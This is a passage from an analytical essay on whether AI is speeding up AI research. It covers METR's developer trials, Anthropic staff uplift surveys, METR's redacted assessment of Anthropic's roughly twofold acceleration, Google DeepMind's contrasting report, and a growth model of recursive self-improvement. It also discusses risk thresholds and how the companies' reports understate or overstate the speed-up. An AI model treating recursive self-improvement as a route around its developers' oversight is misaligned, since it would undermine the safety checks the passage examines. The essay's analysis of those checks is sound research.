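In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, and it published the results in February (METR 2026). The data covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, the ten returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considered the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit had grown.

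The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI doesn't help with seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each, reducing her total from 20 hours to 15.5. If she keeps those three out of the trial, METR will measure no benefit.

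METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), recent models speed developers up materially, but such trials are "now unreliable". People's reluctance to give up AI shows that they expect it to help a lot, but the developers in the first trial expected that too.

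METR has since piloted a design that avoids both problems. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had AI and worked on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

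This is good evidence that the newer model helps more on that task. It is little evidence of how much either model helps compared with no AI, because nobody worked without AI. A series of such comparisons could track how uplift grows from model to model, but one of them would still have to include people working without AI.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Without a reliable trial, the most detailed public figures on AI researchers come from their employers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the two figures mentioned earlier, Claude's 80% share of the code and the eightfold rise in code per engineer compared with 2024. It also reports a March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

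The article's 80% figure covers only production code, and Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more with scripts and experiments included. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The baseline is also inconsistent, as the introduction compares today's output with 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, so only the inclusion of 2025 affects the comparison.

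Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower than the poll's 4x, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate it. One could try to correct the 4x using METR's first trial, but the result depends on the method. Developers in that trial underestimated their time by 39 percentage points. An uplift of 4x means that work takes 25% of its old time, and adding 39 points makes that 64%, for an uplift of about 1.6x. The other method uses a ratio. Tasks in the trial took about 1.5 times as long as developers believed, and dividing 4 by 1.5 gives an uplift of about 2.7x. Nothing in the trial favours one method over the other, and the error may have changed as people gained experience with AI.

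In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also put the true figure at about 1.6x.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic staff's estimates of their uplift from internal models had risen again by November, to about 12x. In February they had given a median of 2x for Opus 4.6. If people exaggerate by the same factor each time, this sixfold growth is more believable than either figure, because the exaggeration cancels out. However, the February figure came from fewer than 20 people and the November one from informal reports, so part of the rise may be due to who answered.

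Surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticized that section.

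The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who saw a 40% chance and one who saw a 0.1% chance would have ticked the same box. Respondents could see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to help rule a dangerous capability level in or out, and the label above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up only with them. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

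METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but largely because of evidence other than the survey, which alone would probably not have persuaded METR. For example, the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science.

### Lines, hours and value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap, because people with AI take on tasks that have become quick to do but were never very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

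Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and AI makes her 1.5 times as fast at her main work. She spends 30 hours on it and does what used to take 45. In the other ten hours she builds dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand, but are worth only as much to the project as 15 hours of her old work. Her week's output would have taken 145 hours without AI, which gives an uplift of 3.6. But it is worth only as much as 60 hours of her old work, so the uplift in value is 1.5. Both figures are correct, but only the second indicates how much faster the research goes.

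Anthropic's article reports that in April Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and that the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the company did not save four years of work.

Estimates of time saved also vary widely. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of sessions in which seven of its technical staff used the coding tool Claude Code, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. They cover only tasks done with Claude Code, so a person's speedup over the whole week would normally be lower.

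Questions about value get closer to what matters, but are harder to answer. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least 10x on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. METR weakly favours the first explanation. It recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers rather than have employees assess their own work.

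Lines of code are the easiest measure of output to count but the least closely tied to value, partly because somebody has to check the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics firm Faros AI. By May 2026 the individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per batch of changes had all grown several times faster. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, though it says code written by Claude was about as good as human code by mid-2026.

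### From eight times the code to twice the research

Kwa (2026), one of the researchers behind METR's time horizons, argues that one can still infer a good deal from the eightfold rise in code. The argument treats research as a combination of code and everything else that researchers do, using a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

research = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

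Suppose researchers spent a share *β* of their time coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of *M* and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 1/2, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Extra code may be of little use without more ideas and analysis to go with it. Kwa therefore varied how easily code can substitute for other work, assuming that researchers divide their time sensibly.

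| How easily code substitutes for other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately (elasticity 1, the formula above) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers should spend less time on it. They could then produce eight times as much only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free most of their coding time for other work. The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two effects balance best when output has risen about 7.4-fold.

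This deals with one objection, but the result still holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's engineers now write 1.83 times as many lines for the same result, the true increase in code is 4.4-fold. Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8x and 2.1x after also adjusting for AI speeding up unimportant code the most. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or write it because working with AI is fun.

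Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, gives these problems more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and the square root of that is 1.6. Rush also objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric.

The estimate is also sensitive to *β*. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median answer among people he asked. Eight to the power of one third is 2, so if researchers used to spend less than a third of their time coding, the formula gives an uplift below 2x even when every line counts in full. With the correction for wordiness, that threshold rises to 47%, close to the 50% Kwa assumed. However, the calculation also assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI makes the other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate rises from 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5x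 is reasonable, but the case for an uplift above 2x is less secure than the table suggests.

### From uplift to pace

According to Todd, Anthropic estimated that a 4x uplift would less than double the overall pace of AI progress.

Labour uplift is a demanding measure here because it covers all of a researcher's work. Cotra compares a 10x uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, with thinking, reading and talking sped up as much as coding. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt similarly takes the 4x to mean that AI would be as valuable to Anthropic as giving all its technical staff four working hours for every hour that passes. Hiring four times as many people would be worth less, because they would have to coordinate.

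The first step is to convert the labour uplift into faster algorithmic progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers end up waiting for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and the supply of compute follows its previous trend, algorithmic progress would speed up by the square root of the labour uplift, so four times the labour would double the pace of progress.

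The second step goes from algorithms to the overall pace. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so it grows from two sources, and faster researchers do not make training chips arrive any sooner. If algorithms normally supply a share *s* of the growth, and algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor *a*, then

overall speed-up = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*)

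With *s* = 1/2 and *a* = 2, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. The table applies both steps to the estimates above, with *s* between 1/2 and 2/3.

| Labour uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x (Greenblatt, for Mythos Preview) | 1.3x | 1.1x to 1.2x |
| 2.5x (inferred from the growth in code) | 1.6x | 1.3x to 1.4x |
| 4x (staff poll, March) | 2x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| 12x (informal staff reports, autumn) | 3.5x | 2.2x to 2.6x |

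Todd estimates that 1.6x labour gives about 1.2x progress. He does not show his calculation, but his estimate is at the upper end of the range in the first row.

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to produce that doubling. Setting the overall speed-up to 2 in the formula gives *a* = 1 + 1/*s*, which is 3 if algorithms supply half of normal growth and 2.5 if they supply two thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. Squaring this range gives a labour uplift of 4x to 9x. Since ideas also get harder to find, she suggests the uplift needed today may be around 10x, though she calls this very uncertain.

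The squaring comes from assuming that labour and experiment compute have equal weight. If labour has weight *w* and compute 1 − *w*, the labour uplift needed is *a*^(1/*w*).

| Weight on labour | Algorithms 2x as fast | 2.5x as fast | 3x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 3.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.55 | 3.5x | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
| 0.3 | 10x | 21x | 39x |

Greenblatt's model uses a weight of 0.55. Kwa applies that weight to AI progress as a whole, without a separate step for training compute, and concludes that an uplift of 3.5x would be enough to double the pace. Including that step raises the required uplift to between 5x and 7x. With a weight of 0.3, the required uplift is so large that it would be more natural to conclude that something besides labour had contributed.

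The supply of experiment compute may have changed too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute. If Anthropic's researchers have twice as much compute as the earlier trend would have given them, and the weights are equal, Cotra's range of 4x to 9x falls to between 2x and 4.5x.

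All of these formulas assume that more labour always helps, however scarce compute is. That is reasonable for small changes but doubtful for tenfold ones. If every good idea needs an experiment of a certain size, faster thinking can speed up progress only to a limit, and perhaps no uplift would be large enough to double the pace.

Cotra notes that her 10x fits surprisingly well with the 12x that staff report. The agreement only mildly supports either number, because other reasonable assumptions would have given 3x or 20x, but it is a reason not to discount staff reports very heavily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Greenblatt, who had cut the staff's 4x to 1.6x, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, far less than METR's estimate. Anthropic's researchers may have judged their own uplift better than the developers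 of 2025 did, or much of the extra pace may have come from something other than their labour.

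## Can a company's report that AI is speeding up its research be checked?

Inferring the pace of progress from researchers' estimates of their uplift requires a chain of assumptions, so measuring the pace directly would be better. Only the company has the data to do this for its newest models. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far by outsiders to work from such data.

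A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the assessment, Anthropic also shared measurements from the main stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts of a future model's scores.

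Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access," but the company could decline individual requests. METR also neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The scores of those models are therefore Anthropic's own measurements. METR had no outside source to confirm them, whereas a financial auditor can ask a client's bank to confirm a balance.

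### How an index gives "twice as fast"

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
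| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Judgement of most of the team, using all the evidence | about 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them |

A figure of 1.9x would mean that Anthropic made almost two years of its earlier progress in one year. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, which matter at least as much. Brinsa reports that METR got the range from 1.1x to 2.9x by changing its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, and that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

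This technical assumption could nearly remove the acceleration or increase it by half, probably because the best models now score near the top of many of Anthropic's benchmarks. Suppose a model gets 95% on a benchmark and its successor gets 97.5%. With a steepness of 1, the formula behind the ECI turns this into a gain of 0.72 units of ability. Now suppose that 2% of the questions have wrong answers in the marking key, so a model that answers every question correctly would score only 98%. The successor is then almost perfect, and rescaling the scores to that ceiling raises the gain to 1.82 units, two and a half times as much. Scores in the middle of the range would hardly change. An assumption about a few very hard or faulty questions can therefore change the most recent part of the curve without much effect on the older part, so an error in that assumption could look like a change of pace.

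METR's time-horizon measurements provide one rough check on the index. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's jump in ECI score into time horizons. The jump was equivalent to about 2.9 doublings in two months, which would have raised the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 87. That is well above 55 hours, the upper end of METR's own interval for an early version of the model. The index may have exaggerated the jump, or the conversion may have been wrong. The mismatch is only slight evidence against the index, because METR's measurements were unreliable at such long horizons.

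### Models the public has not seen

Someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can draw the less dramatic conclusion that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, with the same pace before and after it. Mowshowitz grants that this was defensible until METR added the unreleased models. An estimate of about 1.7x from a recent Anthropic system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) then rose to about 1.9x.

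The change from 1.7x to 1.9x is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The unreleased models matter more because they let METR start distinguishing a one-off jump from a lasting increase in slope months before it otherwise could. Their scores made a lasting increase look more plausible. They did not rule out a jump as well, since dprkay's version of the chart, with a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fitted well. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a four-point jump followed by that slope would produce a gain of about 28.5 points in the first year, the same as a steady 1.9x. In the second year it would produce only 24.5 points, while a steady 1.9x would produce another 28.5.

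An unreleased model has no launch date, so METR used the date it became available to most Anthropic employees. This rule is sensible, partly because it excludes developers' failed experiments, but released models need to be dated the same way. If an analyst dated older models by their launch and the newest ones by their internal availability, the last points on the chart would shift left and the line would look too steep.

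### How analysts attribute a speed-up to AI

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. An analyst has to list the other things that could have raised the pace, estimate how much each contributed and see how much of the increase is left.

METR is confident that training compute does not explain the faster progress, though it is the obvious candidate. Compute could explain it only if compute itself grew faster than it used to. If a company quadruples its training compute every year, both before and after a certain date, compute adds the same amount to progress in both periods and cannot explain a difference between them.

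Tadepalli argued that the computing power used for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Shifting chips towards capabilities research would speed up progress without any help from AI, so the missing check probably also leaves a gap in the evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

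Hiring could also explain some of the speed-up, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. If Anthropic has twice as many researchers as it would have had at its earlier rate of hiring, the formulas that convert labour uplift into pace give an overall speed-up of between 1.2x and 1.3x. That would account for a fifth to a bit more than a quarter of a doubling. METR had the headcount data and could estimate this properly, but it has not published the result.

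Catching up is harder to account for. A company that trails its rivals can copy methods that already work, so its scores may rise quickly while the best models in the world improve no faster than before. A slow early period also raises the ratio of a company's later pace to its earlier one. If Anthropic's models had gained 12 points a year until October 2025 while the best models anywhere gained 15, and both had then gained 22 a year, Anthropic's pace would have risen 1.8-fold and the world's 1.5-fold, even though both improved at the same rate in the second period.

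The drop from 1.9x to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers looks a lot like this. METR itself offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9x overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores are misleading. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

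METR also had direct evidence about AI's part in the speed-up. One researcher explained that before AI, testing an idea could take a day or two of coding, so staff left some ideas untested. With AI, they now try far more. This is a plausible way for AI to speed up research, and it is more informative than the 12x figure from informal staff polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. But staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

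METR guessed that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has risen by 90% and AI supplies four fifths of the rise, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even with perfect data, the share would be somewhat arbitrary, because the effects of different causes multiply. If hiring alone would have given 1.2x and AI alone 1.6x, the two together might give 1.92x, and 0.12 of that gain can't be assigned to either one alone.

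The 80% is AI's current share of the extra pace, while the 1.9x is an average over the whole year. Several commentators have combined the two as if they described the same months. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. If AI's share rose evenly from 20% to 80% over the year, it averaged 50%, and AI's help made the year's progress only about 1.45 times as fast.

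METR mostly describes AI helping people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". So the assessment supports claim 3, that AI is speeding up AI progress as a whole, at least at one company and on tasks with clear answers.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors, along with the company's growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous systems.

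METR also read the private version, and published a second document alongside its assessment, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

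METR is right about this. Anthropic's public sentence was true of the central estimate, but a reader would take "not yet" to mean that the company was some way short of 2x. If the best estimate were 1.97x, with errors equally likely in either direction and a spread like that of METR's interval for the AECI, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure exceeded 2x. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but hardly to the level that "not yet" suggests.

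The number two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety commitments to what its models can do. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic crosses a threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes, or expects, that capabilities are progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. The speed-up must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that work. In the securities filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

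METR is more cautious in its review, calling it "plausible" that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

Part of the disagreement may be about the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If progress averaged 15 points a year but reached 18 during its fastest sustained stretch, a new pace of 30 would be 2x METR's baseline but 1.7x the policy's. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company only expects, and it requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which METR's 80% easily satisfies. Both "imminently" and "already" therefore seem defensible.

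The statements about Anthropic's speed-up between August and November also don't show that it was rising. In August Anthropic said it was not yet 2x. In late September, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5x or more. In November METR put it at around 2x. All three statements would be correct if the speed-up had stayed at 1.9x throughout.

### What readers have to take on trust

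Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

| Question | What METR could publish | What it saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The AECI trend | Key intermediate measures |
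| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | A guess of about 80% | Estimates of algorithmic progress, and its reasons for the guess |
| Could it go on? | It found no clear bottleneck | Details of the bottlenecks and the forecasts |

The public evidence is weakest on the second question. Outsiders can argue about the AECI trend, as dprkay did by redrawing the chart, and can check whether Anthropic's later releases fall on the steeper line. They have no way to check the 80% figure. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

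METR had some ties to Anthropic that bear on how much that judgement is worth. It took no payment from the company but did receive free use of its models, which it spent mostly on analysing the data. One team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also concedes that criticizing redactions could lose it future access to companies, but it criticized them anyway. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected to find much acceleration, which also counts in METR's favour because people are usually harder on evidence that contradicts their expectations.

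The hidden evidence might not settle the argument even if it were published. METR writes that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. Readers can accept a financial auditor's signature without seeing the receipts because accountants share settled rules for turning receipts into a profit figure. There are no settled rules for turning training metrics into a pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, made a similar argument about the risk of losing control of AI six weeks before the assessment appeared. She wrote that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standardized claims that anyone could confirm or refute. If she is right, other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what the rules should be, and a trusted reader inside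 the company can't do that for them.

Anthropic justifies the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, repeated this on the day and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions later in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

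The explanation is believable, since a list of the changes that sped up Anthropic's training would be valuable to any competitor, and publishing it might speed up the whole industry while Anthropic is asking for a slowdown. But a company with much less to hide could give the same explanation, so the secrecy is hardly evidence of how large the speed-up was.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

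In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

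In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic had given a rather different figure. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Google DeepMind's 88% and Anthropic's 26% can both be right. Google DeepMind counted code changes, while Anthropic counted all kinds of research and development work. An AI system can also lead work that a person occasionally steers, so the same project might count toward both figures. Anthropic based its estimate on ratings by its own models, which may define "leading" too loosely, and outsiders can't repeat the estimate.

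The share of work done by AI also does not directly measure how much faster research is going. If Claude's 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work as before (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller if supervising Claude takes a lot of time.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The growth since February is striking, but it is consistent with different forecasts. If the February figure was close to 1%, a straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it in October 2026.

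There are good reasons to think the two companies really differ. AI speeds up research largely through agents that write and run code, and a Google DeepMind employee told Axios (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026) that the company had not prioritized such agents while it was racing to defend its search business from ChatGPT. FutureSearch notes that Argon, released on 13 October, entered the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in ninth place. Researchers with weaker coding agents should get less help from them.

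Each company also uses its own index, and METR's experience with the AECI shows how much the result can depend on the settings. With the assumptions that gave 1.1x, Anthropic could have reported no significant speed-up too. If Google DeepMind had used a saturated or noisy index to hide a speed-up, nobody outside the company could tell, because no outside team has published a study of Google DeepMind's data comparable to METR's.

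A month later the company seemed to change its position. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He meant that AI helps build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than saying the process runs with little human direction.

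Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report can both be true. Suppose easy ideas are running out, and the index's growth would have slowed from 15 points a year to 10 without AI but stays at 15 with it. AI is then responsible for a third of the progress, which makes it a major factor, even though progress has not sped up. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster over the year. Or the pace may have changed between the two statements, though a few weeks would be very little time to notice.

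AI has probably sped up research more at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind, and part of the gap between their reports probably comes from how they measure. Scoring both companies' public models on one outside index would help, but it would leave out the unreleased models, which made a visible difference at Anthropic.

### Reasons to announce and reasons to deny

Anthropic benefits from appearing to make rapid progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that it was preparing what could be the largest share offering ever. Investors will pay more for a company that seems to be outpacing its rivals, and good researchers want to work there. In June, Tom's Hardware raised the suspicion that such incentives lay behind figures Anthropic had published days after filing to go public. The figures were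 all self-reported and unaudited. In one test, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. The result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

A speed-up also supports Anthropic's case for regulation. On 12 September, while METR's team was working at the company, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He has since proposed laws that include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and White's letter to the British committee cites the industry's accelerating progress as the reason for Amodei's appeal. Critics can object that an established company benefits from rules that slow down everyone else.

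Anthropic has equally real reasons to deny a speed-up. Under its own policy, a 2x speed-up crosses a danger threshold and triggers further safety commitments. Politicians also start writing letters, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. It is also embarrassing for a company to be found doubling its pace while its chief executive is asking everyone to slow down.

The phrase "may imminently meet" in the securities filing serves nearly all of these interests. It lets the company tell investors that the technology is accelerating without claiming to have crossed the threshold. It also lets the company warn them of the risk, which offers some protection if they later sue. The phrase could still be true. Such warnings are partly routine, because companies can be sued over a misleading prospectus and their lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

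How much we learn from a company's statement depends on its motives. Suppose a company with shares to sell would announce a doubling 90% of the time if it had happened and 60% of the time if it had not. The announcement is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so a listener who started at 30% should move to about 39%. Suppose instead that the company would rather avoid the subject, and would admit a doubling 50% of the time if it had happened and 5% of the time if it had not. The ratio is then 10, and the same listener should move to 81%. Anthropic has motives both to announce a speedup and to avoid the subject, so its agreement with METR should count for something between these two cases, though nobody can say exactly how much.

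Proof that Anthropic badly wanted to look fast would not change the benchmark scores or show whether the models are improving twice as fast. Such a motive could still have distorted METR's findings through the material Anthropic chose to share, the scores it measured itself and the check it dropped. The redactions are less of a worry because METR saw the redacted evidence before reaching its conclusions.

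Comparing what one company tells different audiences is more useful than guessing at its motives. Anthropic's public and private reports of August covered the same models at the same time, and the public one made the speed-up sound smaller. Its February risk report also erred towards reassurance. It counted a missing survey answer as a no, and METR (2026) criticised its argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate the research well before automating it completely. The other August disclosures were less guarded. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the company had revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming, though his finding assumes that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

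By contrast, Anthropic's June article for the general public led with an eightfold rise in code, which the company itself said overstated the gain in productivity. Google DeepMind's chief likewise suggested a larger speed-up in a November interview than the company's steady index did in October. Both companies have made the speed-up sound larger when talking about their achievements than when writing about risk, though with so few cases this is only a tendency.

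## Would a speed-up in AI research sustain itself?

Even if METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI, it would not follow that the speed-up now sustains itself (claim 5). The doubling could be a one-time gain, and because ideas get harder to find, even maintaining the faster pace takes more and more research effort.

### The growth model

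Economists have a standard equation for technological progress, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the software, roughly how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power, and *E* is research labour, whether people or machines supply it. A higher *λ* means that extra labour speeds up progress more, and a higher *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

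growth rate = *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If *β* is 1 and labour stays the same, each doubling of quality halves its growth rate. A company that doubled its pace and then stopped adding labour would return to its old pace after one more doubling of quality.

Once AI systems do all the research, doubling the efficiency of their software lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Labour therefore grows in proportion to software quality, *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Researchers define the returns to research effort as *r* = *λ*/*β*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growth in labour more than offsets the growing difficulty of research, and slows down if *r* is below 1, even with full automation.

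The table uses a *β* of 1 and an assumed first doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency.

| *r* | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 0.81 | × 1.23 | 136 months |
| 1 | × 1 | × 1 | 45 months |
| 1.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 15 months |

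Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take over 11 years in the first case and 15 months in the last. With *r* at 1.5, doubling times shrink as they do in the time-horizon example, so infinitely many more doublings would fit into the following two weeks. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* will eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

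### Where the estimates of r come from

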